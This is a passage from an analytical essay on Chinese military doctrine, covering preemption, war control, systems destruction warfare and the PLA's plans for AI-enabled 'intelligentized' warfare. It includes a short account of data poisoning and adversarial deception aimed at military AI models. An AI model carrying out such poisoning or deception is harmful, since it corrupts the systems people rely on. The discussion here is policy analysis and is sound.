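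The lesson is dangerous because a buildup can have more than one purpose. Washington might send carriers toward Taiwan to discourage a war, but a Chinese commander who had studied Iraq could see them as the start of a deployment he must not let the enemy finish. The RAND researchers inferred that Chinese leaders might consider attacking American forces on their way to a crisis, even if Washington had sent them as a deterrent. They based this partly on Lu's article, which they quote more than any other source on preemption. Lu's is only one signed article, but the worry about letting a stronger enemy assemble appears widely in other writings.

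### A textbook opening phase

These writings are general enough to assemble an opening phase from, but the result would be a composite and not a war plan. The RAND researchers found no Chinese source that named the American bases the PLA would attack. Most of the writers seem to have had a war over Taiwan in mind.

According to Thomas, PLA writers want officers to identify critical infrastructure targets for special operations long before a war. As a crisis grows, China would build a political case for using force while keeping its military preparations quiet, a phase that Indian Defence Review calls "external calm and internal intensity."

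The Party's leaders then conclude that diplomacy has failed, choose the aim of the war and set its limits. They also decide what to do about the United States. According to Shugart, Chinese writers believe that American leaders would weigh the risks and costs before intervening, and that visible Chinese strength could persuade them to stay out. The sudden blow against American forces is meant for use if that deterrence fails.

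The forces move next, and Wang and Zhang suggest using a military exercise to hide these preparations for an attack. Units that appear to be training would disperse to firing positions, keep radio silence and wait.

The PLA's first attacks would target command and reconnaissance. PLA writers distinguish "soft" attacks, such as jamming and computer intrusion, from "hard" ones with missiles, explosives or directed energy. The PLA would use both against command posts, radars, communications and the satellites that watch the region, leaving the enemy "blind" and "deaf," as Wang and Zhang put it. It would strike air bases at almost the same time, because Chinese analysts think the most efficient way to win control of the air is to attack aircraft and runways on the ground. Israel did this to Egypt in 1967. Special forces might also sabotage bases, ports and depots behind the front.

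The PLA would then have to move fast. Most of its aircraft would join missiles, naval guns and electronic warfare units in the first battle, and the ground forces or the fleet would exploit the confusion before the enemy could recover. Chinese writers call this fighting a quick battle to force a quick resolution.

The hardest choice in the sequence is whether the first wave should include American bases in Japan and Guam. The principle of striking first favors attacking them, because the PLA may otherwise have to fight the same forces later, when they are ready. But an attack would make it almost certain that the United States enters the war, which China hopes to deter. RAND's interviews with Chinese officers suggest a middle course, in which China would threaten Japan so that Tokyo refused to let the Americans use its bases. The choice depends on a political guess about how Washington and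 Tokyo would react, so no general rule about the initiative can settle it.

### War control

PLA writers seldom use the word "escalation." They write about containing crises, containing war and controlling war, and the last of these covers all phases of an armed conflict. *War Control* (Laird, 2017), a review of authoritative Chinese writings since about 2008, finds that the subject has become much more prominent than it was in the early 2000s. According to a 2001 Chinese journal article that Thomas summarizes, war control in peacetime means preparing for war while keeping one from breaking out, and in wartime it means stopping the war from spreading or growing more intense.

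Controlling a war starts with limiting its aims. In a local war, a government uses force for a specific political purpose, such as taking back an island, without trying to destroy the other state. It combines military action with diplomacy and economic pressure. The 2013 *Science of Military Strategy* traces this restraint to nuclear weapons, which made war far too destructive for most political purposes.

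But Laird finds that Chinese strategists' main fear, ahead of nuclear war, is that an uncontrolled local war would derail the economy, cause unrest at home and threaten the Party's legitimacy. The 2020 strategy textbook, in a chapter translated by CSIS, a Washington research institute, also warns that a mishandled crisis could become a war and destroy the "hard-won achievements of reform and opening up." The Party rests its claim to rule on growing prosperity, so it has good reason to fear the economic damage from even a war that it wins.

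Signalling is meant to show each side what the other wants and how far it will go. In graded escalation, a government can raise its alert level, hold exercises, test missiles or issue warnings, and go further only if the milder steps fail, which gives the opponent a chance to give way at every stage. This can also go wrong, as it did in March 1996, when the PLA fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan's main ports shortly before the island's first direct presidential election. The United States responded by sending two carrier groups to the area, and Taiwan's voters elected the candidate Beijing most wanted to weaken.

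The last part of keeping a war under control is ending it. A state that wants a limited war has to stop while it is ahead, preferably at a moment of its own choosing. China did so against India in 1962. It attacked on 20 October, paused and offered talks, attacked again in November, and then declared a unilateral ceasefire and withdrew from much of the ground it had taken. It kept the territory it cared about most, a plateau crossed by a strategic road.

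In 1962, China could strike hard and still keep the war under control because India had no good way to escalate. China could decide both how the war began and how it ended. An opponent with nuclear weapons, a larger economy and allies nearby might keep fighting after China stopped.

### Where the two ideas collide

The political scientist Alexander George saw a similar conflict in American strategy during the Cold War, and Laird applies his analysis to China. Soldiers in a crisis want to protect their forces, raise readiness and seize the initiative. Leaders who are trying to avoid a larger war need a slower pace, with pauses long enough for each side to receive, consider and answer a proposal. In the PLA's textbook opening, the best time for a first strike is before the enemy has finished deploying, so a pause for diplomacy uses up that time.

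Surprise also undermines signalling. A large exercise near Taiwan can be a warning to Taipei, but Wang and Zhang recommend using exercises as cover for an attack. If the PLA uses exercises for both purposes, foreign governments cannot safely treat any exercise as only a warning.

Laird found Chinese strategists arguing that China could attack satellites and networks early in a war with a major enemy at comparatively low risk of escalation. But some American satellites that track conventional missiles also watch for nuclear ones. If China disabled them in the first hour, American officers might not be able to tell whether it was keeping the war limited to a battle near Taiwan or preparing a nuclear strike.

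A commander who puts 80 percent of his aircraft into the first battle also has little left for gradual escalation. His political leaders can still threaten to do more, but they would badly want to avoid many of the remaining steps, such as attacks on the American mainland or nuclear threats.

### How well the PLA understands escalation

Foreign analysts have mostly judged PLA thinking on escalation to be immature. In 2006 Lonnie Henley, then the senior officer for East Asia at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, concluded that Chinese military writers were still at an early stage in their thinking on the subject. In 2008 a RAND team called the writings "undertheorized and still under development". Laird found in 2017 that Chinese writers were paying far more attention to escalation, but that their work had similar gaps.

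He lists five gaps in the Chinese writing. Chinese writers did not explain how a war might escalate through accident or misunderstanding as well as by choice. They did not discuss the risks of their favorite principles, including seizing the initiative, treating crises as opportunities and refusing to make the first contact in disputes over sovereignty. They did not consider that an enemy might see a Chinese action as crossing one of its red lines. They wrote as though signals of growing nuclear strength would make an enemy back down, and did not consider that they might have the opposite effect. They also did not discuss the dangers of launching nuclear missiles on warning of an attack.

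In Laird's reading, Chinese strategists also believe that leaders can control a war if they follow the right scientific principles, and that better sensors, communications and precision weapons have made this easier. Many Western strategists, following Carl von Clausewitz, think chance and confusion make such control unreliable. The Chinese view seems too confident, especially because the PLA would start by trying to disable the enemy's sensors and communications, and the enemy would try to do the same to China's.

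Laird does not read Chinese and relied on passages that a colleague found and translated. He also left out civilian scholars, some of whom may think more carefully about crises than officers do. He accepts that the PLA might keep its franker discussions secret to avoid revealing its weaknesses. His review is better evidence of what Chinese officers learn from their textbooks than of what Xi's advisers would tell him in a crisis.

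The 2020 textbook also slightly weakens his first criticism. Its chapter on crises warns that they may "spiral out of control," which at least acknowledges that a war can start without anyone quite choosing it. But the warning does not explain how a Chinese first strike might itself cause the loss of control.

### Certain war and a worsening balance

The advice to strike first once war is certain is easy to confuse with a case for preventive war, in which China would attack because the balance of power was moving against it.

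PLA writings support striking first once war is certain. In the officers' papers, the first strike comes after diplomacy has failed, and for the author Thomas cites, the struggle for the initiative begins once conflict has become inevitable. Even Lu, the boldest of these writers, treats preemption as a response to an enemy's offense against Chinese sovereignty, under the broad reading of the "first shot."

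None of them argues for preventive war. Lu's wording comes closest, because he urges China to attack "before the enemy acquires a high-tech edge." He means an edge "in the war zone," which the enemy gains by moving existing aircraft, ships and satellites into position, not a rival's general technological rise. Although he also warned that the technological gap between China and its likely enemies was growing, he did not argue for starting a war before it grew wider, only for striking early in a war that had other causes.

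War control also counts against preventive war. If Chinese leaders fear that even a small war could ruin the country's development, they have a strong reason not to start one over a danger that may never arrive.

However, the published texts do not explain how leaders should decide that war has become certain. Leaders who took a rival's growing strength as proof would be making an inference that is not in the campaign writings.

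## Systems destruction warfare

Since the late 1990s, PLA writers have developed a theory of what to attack, including in an early strike, that they call systems destruction warfare. They think a modern force can win by paralyzing its enemy's linked system of sensors, headquarters, networks and weapons, without destroying most of the enemy's troops, ships or aircraft. The theory gives the PLA a strong reason to attack an enemy's military AI, but it is much less clear whether it gives the PLA a reason to attack the companies that build the AI.

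### The operational system

*Systems Confrontation and System Destruction Warfare* (Engstrom 2018), a RAND study, pieces the theory together from Chinese textbooks, journals and white papers. These sources describe modern war as a contest between two "operational systems," where earlier generations saw a contest between two armies. The Chinese term for such a system, *tixi*, means a large system made up of smaller ones.

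Most Chinese authors divide an operational system into five parts. The command system consists of the commanders, their staffs and command posts, and the networks that carry their orders. The firepower strike system attacks with missiles, aircraft, ships and ground forces. The information confrontation system attacks the enemy's networks and signals and protects those of its own side. The reconnaissance and intelligence system monitors the enemy from space, air, sea and land. The support system supplies and repairs the rest of the force and provides its communications and other information services. Some authors list four parts or seven, but these cover much the same functions.

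The PLA would assemble its own operational system for a particular war, because a blockade needs a different mix of forces from the defense of a coast. Only some parts of the system, such as the intelligence network, exist in peacetime.

PLA writers sum up the benefit of linking forces as "1 + 1 > 2." A missile battery with a range of 300 kilometers is much more useful if a distant radar supplies it with targeting data. PLA writers also use "1 + 1 < 2" for a system in which one part's failure weakens the others. If the radar fails, the battery may still have all its missiles but be unable to locate distant targets.

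### Winning by paralysis

The theory of victory is that an enemy "loses the will and ability to resist" once its operational system stops working. In the 2013 *Science of Military Strategy*, which Burke and colleagues quote, the Academy of Military Sciences argued that a side could win this way "without massively annihilating the enemy's vital strengths." *Gaining Victory in Systems Warfare* (Cozad, Engstrom and colleagues, 2023) reports the same ideas in the National Defense University's 2020 textbook, so they have lasted through at least one change of authors and institution. *System Destruction Warfare and the PLA* (Wuthnow, 2026), a set of slides for teaching American officers, adds that the attacker's own system has to keep working. If both sides blind each other, they return to an older kind of war, which the side with more ships and shells may win.

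The PLA drew the theory largely from two American-led wars. In 1991, Iraq's army could no longer fight as a coordinated force even before the coalition had destroyed it. Yugoslavia lost in 1999 even though its army came through NATO's bombing relatively intact.

Kosovo is weaker evidence for systems destruction warfare than PLA writers suppose. NATO also bombed bridges, oil refineries and the power grid, and analysts still dispute whether the Yugoslav leader, Slobodan Milošević, gave in because of the economic damage, the loss of Russian support or the fear of a ground invasion. The war showed that an attacker can win without annihilating an army, but not that NATO won by paralyzing the army. The theory is sound about the ability to resist, since a force that cannot find its enemy cannot shoot at it. But the will to resist depends on politics, and losing its radars may only make a government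 angrier.

### Four kinds of target

An attacker following this theory looks for bottlenecks, the few points whose loss would most harm the whole system. Engstrom found that PLA writers sort the targets into four kinds, though they still disagree about the details.

They generally rank the flow of information first. For example, the PLA might jam the data link between a surveillance aircraft and its headquarters. The aircraft would still detect ships, but headquarters wouldn't know about them and would be "information isolated."

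The next targets are the system's essential elements, the capabilities it cannot do without, such as command, reconnaissance and firepower. A missile strike on the headquarters that runs an air campaign would be an attack on command. Chinese authors say little about which elements matter most, perhaps because the subject is sensitive.

An attack on the system's structure targets the physical sites that make up a whole network. The PLA might destroy radar stations, relay towers and backup command posts across a region until they stopped working as a network. Engstrom calls this approach "target-heavy" because it could take many accurate strikes over a wide area.

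The remaining kind of target is tempo, the order and speed of the enemy's actions. Suppose the PLA destroys a missile launcher just before its crew receives the order to fire. The enemy's headquarters has to notice the loss, find another launcher, check that the missile's intended target has not moved and issue a new order. The enemy loses both the launcher and the time these steps take, during which the intended target may escape.

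### From theory to target lists

Target-centric warfare is the PLA's attempt to turn these ideas into a procedure that a staff can carry out. Commanders start with a list of targets, rather than the units they have, and build a small, specialized force for each target. The Jinan Military Region began testing the idea in 2009. In an exercise called Vanguard-2011, according to Burke and colleagues, officers used software that listed targets and graded each by the destruction required and the likely casualties. The trials ended in 2012, and the PLA used the results in later exercises and training.

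A 2015 National Defense University book on target-centric warfare says that destroying the enemy's information systems should be "the very first thing considered," because it is "both a cheap and effective way" to bring down the whole system. Cozad and colleagues at RAND, who quote the book, doubt that it would be cheap or easy.

PLA writers began to discuss multi-domain precision warfare in 2021. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) reports that they describe it as the military's "core operational concept." The PLA would link its forces on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace, use big data and AI to find weak points in the American operational system, and then hit them from several directions at once. This follows the same logic as systems destruction warfare, but software would do more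 of the searching for weak points. Wuthnow's June 2026 slides treat "multi-domain integrated joint ops" as a related idea that the PLA is still developing.

All of these concepts depend on speed, but in practice the PLA may not let its officers act quickly. Target-centric warfare calls for lower-level commanders to make more decisions themselves. But in October 2025 *PLA Daily* published an article, probably by a professor at the army's command college, arguing that officers must report any change in an operation's main focus and get approval from above. The Jamestown Foundation's *New Emphases in the PLA's Operational Centers of Gravity* found no such requirement in three earlier articles on the subject and reads it as a sign that senior leaders distrust frontline officers. The *PLA Daily* article also stresses targets that are only worth hitting for a short time, such as mobile missile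 launchers, and a commander who has to wait for permission will miss some of them.

### A kill chain with AI in it

If a Chinese landing fleet crossed the Taiwan Strait, an American force trying to stop it would use satellites and drones to detect several hundred ships. Data links would carry the images to a command center, where AI software would separate the landing ships from ferries and decoys, estimate which ones carry tanks, and suggest which missile to fire at which ship. An officer would approve the list, a bomber and a submarine would fire, and another drone would look at the damage so that the cycle could begin again. This sequence is a kill chain. PLA writers call it "reconnaissance-control-attack-evaluation," and they think every operational system has one.

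A chain like this is fragile because every step must succeed. If detecting a ship, sending the data, identifying the ship, ordering the strike and hitting the target each succeed nine times in ten, the whole chain succeeds about 59 percent of the time. If the PLA jams the data links so that they work only three times in ten, the chain's success rate falls to about 20 percent, even with every American satellite and missile undamaged.

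Delay can be as damaging as failure. A ship moving at 20 knots covers about 2.5 kilometers in four minutes and 25 kilometers in forty. If the AI aid sorts the images in four minutes and human analysts need forty, the ship could be anywhere in an area a hundred times larger when the humans finish than when the AI does. A missile with a small radar in its nose may then fail to find the ship.

Under the theory, the data links would be the top target here, since all the other steps depend on them. The AI aid would probably be a close second. It processes the information that the links carry, has become part of command, and sets the tempo of the whole force, so one successful attack on it would do three of the four kinds of damage that PLA writers want. The PLA could attack the aid without physically striking it, by corrupting its data or building decoys that cause the software to send missiles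 at barges.

That ranking is an inference. Most of the Chinese books Engstrom used appeared between 2000 and 2015, before any military had AI of this kind, so they contain no category for it. More recent Chinese writing supports the ranking, however. CNA's *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* finds that Chinese authors consider data, algorithms and computing power central to future war. A PLA officer who thinks his own force depends on these things will probably look for them in the enemy's force too.

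But software may be a harder target than the others the theory emphasizes. The US military can copy a trained AI model in minutes and run it in several places, which nobody can do with a satellite. An AI aid that also runs on computers aboard each ship is much less of a bottleneck than one that runs only in one distant building.

### Data centers, chip plants and laboratories

The theory is about forces at war. One can test whether it covers a civilian site by asking how the loss of that site would affect the enemy's operational system during the war.

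A commercial data center might well count. If the identification software in the example ran on rented machines in a company's building, that building would be part of the kill chain and would fit easily into what PLA writers call the support system. The answer is similar under the law of war. China has joined the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that covers wars between states. Under that protocol, a civilian object can become a lawful target if its use makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. A data center that only runs payroll for a supermarket chain would fail both tests. Many large data centers do both military and civilian work, and outsiders usually cannot tell which machines do which.

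Iran has already acted on this uncertainty. On 1 March 2026, after the United States and Israel had attacked it, its drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and another strike damaged one in Bahrain. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* judges it highly likely that Iran hit the Emirati sites on purpose. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they wanted to identify what role the sites had in supporting enemy military and intelligence work.

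The role may have been small, because American rules require cloud companies to keep government and military data in the United States or on Defense Department bases, according to an article from Georgia Tech. The US military does run an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude on Amazon's cloud, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*. But the known damage was to banks, payment services and ride-hailing apps, which were disrupted for more than a day. In April an Iranian general also threatened OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi if the United States bombed Iran's power and desalination plants, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). That was a threat of reprisal and had little to do with paralyzing an army. The episode shows that a government at war may treat AI companies' buildings as fair targets, but it is not evidence about the PLA.

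A chip plant is a poor target under this theory. An advanced chip typically takes three months or more to make, and then somebody has to install it in a server or a weapon, so destroying the plant would not blind any American ships in the first weeks of a war. It would matter in a war that lasted for years, but PLA writers hope to avoid a long war of wearing down the enemy's industry.

An AI laboratory usually fits the theory worst of all. The military already has its current model on its own machines, so an attack on the laboratory would mainly prevent the next one. But if the laboratory's staff and computers were taking part in the war, for example by using a new model every day to find flaws in Chinese networks, it would be doing the work of an information confrontation system, whatever its legal status. Without such a role, an attack on it would be preventive and would need a justification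 other than this theory.

Some Chinese writing defines the enemy's system more broadly. In *Dean Cheng Testimony* (2022), Cheng told a US congressional commission that the PLA assumes an adversary's forces are networked with its government, infrastructure and institutions, and regards those networks as "essential targets." The U.S. Department of Defense reports that the PLA sees war as "a clash of national systems," civilian as well as military. The department expects China's first cyber targets in a conflict to include politically and economically important civilian ones. Chinese hackers have already infiltrated American critical infrastructure in a campaign known as Volt Typhoon.

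The word *tixi* makes this widening easy. Engstrom notes that no objective line separates a system from the larger system it belongs to, so a writer can include the whole American technology industry in the enemy's system. But a commander uses the theory to pick out a few critical points from thousands of possible targets, and it can't help him do that if every server in Virginia is part of the system.

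Attacks on civilian sites also have a different purpose from systems destruction. The Defense Department thinks such cyberattacks would aim to keep the United States out of a war by frightening the public and its leaders. Wuthnow similarly distinguishes systems destruction, which is aimed at American military power, from China's nuclear and other strategic weapons, which are aimed at American political will. An attack on a commercial AI company would mostly count as an attempt to break political will, unless the military was using the company's machines to fight.

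### Damage without collapse

The main technical objection is that a well-built network does not collapse when it loses a few points. In the kill chain above, jamming cut the data link's success rate to 30 percent. If the Americans had three separate links, each equally jammed but failing independently, at least one would get through about 66 percent of the time, and the success rate of the whole chain would recover from 20 percent to about 43 percent. The chain would still succeed far less often than it did before the jamming, but it would not be paralyzed.

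Ukraine is the best recent example. Within hours of Russia's invasion in February 2022, a cyberattack disabled thousands of satellite modems, some of which the Ukrainian military relied on. Starlink terminals began to arrive within days, and Ukraine's forces kept fighting. The Defense Department reports that the PLA is applying lessons about distributed satellite communications to its own forces and training.

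PLA writers expect to need more than one strike. The academy's 2013 textbook calls for repeated strikes on targets that have "newly restored functioning." PLA writers also want their own operational systems to recover by having fresh units take over from damaged ones, and an American force could do the same. Repeated strikes use up missiles and time, and a war that needs them is harder to keep short. This is a problem for a military whose leaders worry so much about keeping wars under control.

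Partial damage might still be enough. According to Burke and colleagues, PLA researchers expect to dominate information only during the critical phases of a campaign. If the landing fleet needs two days to cross and unload, the PLA has to halve the effectiveness of the American kill chain for those two days, and American repairs on the third day may not matter much.

Even that requires the PLA to know which points matter. Two PLA authors quoted by Cozad and colleagues at RAND admit that, for the army at least, it is "not easy to detect and determine the key nodes" of an enemy's system, and harder still to hit them. The RAND team, which finished its research in late 2021, also found that the PLA saw itself as the weaker side overall. Wuthnow, writing more recently, judges that the PLA is now in a stronger position to fight this way, though he still lists corruption, micromanagement and officers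 with little experience outside their own service as weaknesses.

The PLA has never tried the theory in a war, so nobody knows how well it would work. Exercises on the PLA's own test ranges cannot show how an American headquarters would behave after losing half its links. The wars that inspired the theory, against Iraq and Yugoslavia, are also a poor guide because the attacker was much stronger than the defender. Neither country could do much to American satellites and headquarters in return, but the United States could do great damage to China's.

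## Intelligentized warfare

"Intelligentized warfare" is the PLA's term for war in which AI shapes what forces can see, what their commanders decide and how their weapons act. PLA writers still expect a contest between operational systems, but they want software to do much of the planning. They also think that missiles and satellites already favor the side that acts sooner, and that AI will increase this advantage. They have much more theory than evidence for this, as some of them acknowledge.

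### After mechanization and informatization

Chinese writers divide military modernization into three overlapping stages. Mechanization gives an army large numbers of modern tanks, ships and aircraft. Informatization connects them, so that a radar on one ship can guide a missile from another. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND review (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), explains that the third stage, intelligentization, follows because a connected force produces more data than people can manage. The PLA wants AI to sort the data, speed up decisions and control some of the weapons.

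Xi told the PLA to speed up intelligentization in his 2017 speech to the Party congress. The government wrote in its 2019 white paper that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon," and the National Defense University covered the subject in its 2020 strategy textbook. In March 2026, a military spokesman named intelligentization among the priorities for defense spending for the first time, according to *Defense Spending Names "Intelligentization" for the First Time* (Guo, 2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper Global Times. In July 2026, Xi called for an intelligent military system.

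Despite this attention, the PLA still treats intelligentized warfare as something it is moving toward. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Bresnick (2024) notes that the PLA had released no official guidance on how it would fight such a war and had kept the definition vague. Zhang Junshe, a Chinese military expert whom Guo interviewed, said that the PLA had basically completed mechanization and made important progress on informatization, but had only just started intelligentization.

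The PLA's own vocabulary is further evidence of this. In November 2026 the PLA was distributing a new dictionary of military terms to replace the 2011 edition, with more than 80 percent of the content updated. The new edition adds an entry for "unmanned swarm saturation attack." Yet an expert who helped compile it said it meets the needs of joint operations under future "informatized" conditions (Kang and Jia 2026, *New Words and Meanings in the New Military Dictionary*).

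### How AI would help the PLA fight

Wang and colleagues reviewed more than 100 articles published in 16 PLA-linked journals between January 2024 and July 2025, along with officers' public statements and press reports. The main subject was the kill chain. *PLA Daily* alone ran one or two articles a month on how AI could improve it. Some of the articles reviewed were by members of combat units, including an air defense brigade in the Eastern Theater Command, which would fight a war over Taiwan.

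Two authors from that brigade describe how a machine-planned kill chain might work. Headquarters would issue a list of targets as they appeared, without deciding in advance which unit would attack each one. Software would compare the damage that each available weapon could do, assign the strikes and connect the weapons to the sensors. It would not matter to headquarters whether a ship or a ground launcher fired the missile. The authors call this method "order dispatch," a term Chinese ride-hailing apps also use for matching drivers with passengers.

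Much of the research Wang and colleagues found deals with single steps in this chain. PLA scientists are working on software that recognizes radar jamming, cleans up underwater images, tracks ships and plans missile paths. Others want to predict an approaching drone's purpose, because a force that mistakes a decoy for an attacker wastes a missile on it.

AI would also change how commanders choose a plan. *Understanding the Change in Cognition in Intelligentized Warfare* (Zhang Guangshan and Meng, 2026), a *PLA Daily* essay, argues that algorithms can analyze signals and network data from the whole battlefield in seconds or milliseconds. It suggests that software could, for example, identify an enemy commander's habits from a mass of communications. The software would then list possible plans, with the odds and costs of each. The commander would choose one that was good enough, because the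 best plan might change before anyone found it.

Swarms of unmanned weapons are meant to overwhelm an enemy's defenses by number. Major General Zeng Haiqing has described cheap drones, ground vehicles and underwater craft that divide tasks among themselves and attack together. Suppose a warship carries 60 interceptor missiles and fires two at each incoming drone. It can engage 30 drones, and the thirty-first will get through even if the ship's radar is perfect. Chinese state television reported in January 2026 that researchers at the National University of Defense Technology had tested software that let one operator control more than 200 drones. China leads the world in making cheap drones, so a war where quantity mattered more than quality would favor it.

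An attacker can also target the algorithms and data of an enemy that relies on AI. PLA writers mostly discuss this as a danger to their own forces, but the methods would work just as well against anyone else's. In *Grasping the Features of Operational Systems' Intelligentized Evolution*, another *PLA Daily* essay, Sheng, Liang and Song (2026) warn of data poisoning, in which an attacker adds false examples to a model's training data. If enough pictures of landing ships are labeled "ferry," the model may learn to overlook landing ships, and its owners may not notice until a battle. The attacker has to do this before the enemy trains the model, perhaps years before a war.

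Another method is to fool a model the enemy has already trained, for instance by painting a vehicle in a pattern that the software misreads. Sheng and colleagues think such failures are worse in a connected force, because one system's mistake can spread quickly to other systems that act on it.

Two professors at the PLA's Army Engineering University worry that an enemy might attack the computing centers or power plants that the PLA's AI depends on. They are writing about Chinese sites, but their concern shows that PLA authors already think of computing centers as wartime targets, which the older books on systems destruction could not show.

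PLA authors also expect each side to try to manipulate what the other perceives and believes. On the battlefield, this includes using fake signals, maps and videos to mislead the enemy's AI. One pair of authors thinks AI may "change the nature of the fog of war" without clearing it. It also includes what Chinese writers call cognitive warfare, which targets the beliefs and morale of soldiers, leaders and the public. Chinese scholars fear that an enemy could use AI-generated disinformation to disrupt the PLA's strategic judgment.

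### Why PLA authors want to be first

*PLA Daily* published at least eight articles on military AI between 16 October and 25 November 2026, and several stress the need to be first. Zhang Xicheng (2026), in *Striving to Be First on the Intelligentized Track*, compares preparing for intelligentized war to a quiz question that goes to whoever hits the buzzer first. He warns that a military that falls "half a beat" behind will hardly get another chance to overtake its rivals.

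According to Bresnick, Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, formerly of the Central Military Commission, called intelligentization a "rare opportunity" for China to overtake its competitors on the curve. Liu meant that a change in technology lets a weaker power pass a stronger one that has invested heavily in the older kind of war. He used the image hopefully, but Zhang now uses it to warn that the opportunity may not come again.

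The essays also draw on Marxist ideas about technology. *PLA Daily*'s *Grasping the Timing and Trend of Military Intelligentization* (2026) opens with Friedrich Engels's remark that new technology forces changes in how armies fight, often against their commanders' will. *Using AI Well to Empower Combat Capability* (Zhang Kejin, Li and Mao, 2026), a report on a training exercise, ends with a similar comment that whoever masters new technology first holds the initiative. On this view, armies have no choice but to compete for new technology.

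Zhang Xicheng's buzzer metaphor is about adopting technology first, not striking first. He wants officers to train harder and give up old habits, and he does not discuss in his column when China should go to war.

The argument about speed in battle comes closer to a case for shooting first. Suppose two forces have ten missile launchers each, every launcher fires one missile at an enemy launcher, and half the missiles destroy their targets. If both sides fire together, each has five launchers left. If one side's missiles land before the other can fire, the first side destroys five launchers, faces only five missiles in return, and ends up with seven or eight launchers against five. A lead of a few minutes decides this exchange between equal forces, so an army that believes AI can provide that lead will want to fire first.

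But the defender can have fast software too. If it detects the launch and fires back before the missiles arrive, both sides again end up with five launchers. Shooting first then gains nothing, though the defender now has a system that may open fire on a false alarm.

Sheng and colleagues make a different argument about speed, focusing on how fast a force learns during a war. They write that a force's strength used to be largely fixed before the fighting began. A force with AI can keep retraining its models on new data, so the longer a war lasts, the further the faster learner pulls ahead. If they are right, the slower learner has a reason to do most of its damage early and end the war quickly, while the faster one can wait. Sheng and colleagues do not draw this conclusion. They also think that no initial advantage will last, which would give the side that is behind some reason to be patient.

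AI might also affect when Chinese leaders think a war has begun. Zhang Guangshan and Meng expect it to move commanders from "lagging response" to shaping events in advance. They describe a fairly modest system that studies past behavior and current data, forecasts what the enemy will do and gives a warning. But active defense depends on whether the enemy has acted, and China has never said publicly how strong the signs of an attack must be before it may respond. If the system put the chance of an American strike within two days at 80 percent, a general could use that figure to argue that the signs were strong enough, even if nobody could check it. The essay does not discuss this possibility.

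### Weaknesses that Chinese authors admit

Chinese specialists are less confident than the newspaper essays suggest. Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and focused on the 59 that discussed obstacles. PLA officers and researchers wrote 20 of these, and most of the others came from the defense industry and civilian universities. Many authors thought the PLA was behind the US military in developing and fielding AI. They doubted that the PLA could protect its networks from intrusion, keep communications working in an intense war or build AI that its soldiers could trust. They also complained of poor data, inadequate sensors and weak testing standards.

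Bresnick treated an author's recommendations as signs of a weakness, because Chinese experts can damage their careers by criticizing the PLA openly. This approach is sensible, but it may also count routine calls for more research as signs of weakness. The articles also predate the wide use of large language models.

Even so, Wang and colleagues found many of the same complaints in articles from 2024 and 2025. The PLA lacks real data on complex air combat and underwater conditions. Its researchers propose collecting more data in exercises, designing algorithms that learn from small samples, and creating artificial data. Artificial data cannot fully solve the problem, because simulated American pilots behave the way Chinese programmers expect real ones to.

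The officers who would use the AI are another worry. The PLA has long complained of the "five incapables," meaning commanders who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy their forces or handle surprises. AI might help such officers, but it might also give them more ways to make mistakes. PLA authors warn that software can trap its users in an "information cocoon," in which they stop looking for explanations beyond those the system offers. They also worry that AI will make mistakes so unlike human ones that nobody thinks to check for them.

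Zhang Xicheng makes similar complaints in his November 2026 column, and they carry more weight because the rest of the column is a call to action. He writes that some units have received new equipment but still plan by old experience and use intelligent systems as if fighting a mechanized war. Without shared data and trained people, he argues, even advanced machines are only scattered "technological ornaments." He also warns against systems that stay in the laboratory or on the display stand and are never tested against a realistic opponent.

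Wang and colleagues judged that AI models, as of late 2025, were too brittle for full autonomy in combat because they lacked a reliable understanding of how the world works. AI has improved quickly since then, so this judgment may be out of date. But even a much better model would still lack data on how an American carrier group reacts to an attack.

### Escalation and human control

Wang and colleagues found that PLA authors paid little attention to several dangers that Western writers routinely discuss, including the risks that AI escalates a war or acts outside human control. The RAND team calls these potential blind spots and suggests them as topics for talks between the United States and China.

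Other evidence makes the gap look narrower. Many writers in Bresnick's earlier sample worried that untrustworthy AI could start or escalate a war, kill civilians or fire on friendly forces. Differences between the two samples probably explain some of the contrast. Bresnick included civilian academics and articles on ethics and strategic stability, while many of the articles in the RAND review are technical. An engineer writing about how to track a ship has little reason to discuss how a crisis might escalate.

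When Chinese writers cited in the RAND review do discuss the danger of war, they may be thinking only of the other side's weapons. Researchers at the National University of Defense Technology argue that autonomous weapons would make a "hegemonic country," plainly meaning the United States, more willing to intervene abroad because it would risk fewer of its own soldiers. The same reasoning would apply to a Chinese government with a large fleet of drones.

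Sheng and colleagues, writing in November 2026, after the period RAND covered, are more even-handed. They warn that highly autonomous offensive weapons could lower the threshold for conflict, increase the risk of misjudgment and upset strategic stability. They want people to keep final control and governments to agree on red lines for military AI. They spend only one paragraph of a long essay on this and do not ask which Chinese weapons or plans might create these risks. PLA authors evidently know about the danger but have published little on how to avoid it.

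They also disagree about how much to leave to machines. Yang (2026), in *Handling the Dialectical Relationships in Intelligentized Joint Operations Planning*, wants AI to sort data, run simulations and draft plans. Commanders would still set the goals, approve the final plan, control the strategic tempo and decide on major risks. Sheng and colleagues expect people to move gradually from approving each step to supervising the system, and perhaps eventually to letting it adapt on its own within rules they have set.

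Yang's approach would sacrifice some of the speed that the PLA hopes to gain. A machine may propose a strike in two seconds, but if an officer needs ten minutes to approve it, the kill chain takes a little over ten minutes. Sheng and colleagues would avoid that delay by authorizing the machine in advance, but then someone has to foresee the situations in which the machine will use that authority. The Party probably prefers Yang's approach, at least for large decisions, because it distrusts even its own frontline officers.

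Wang and colleagues found no PLA article specifically about developing politically loyal AI, although the Party might also be expected to demand it. Other parts of the government, by contrast, have made detailed rules on what AI may say. Wang and colleagues suggest that the PLA may assume any system it uses already meets the Party's requirements.

### What the PLA has bought and tried

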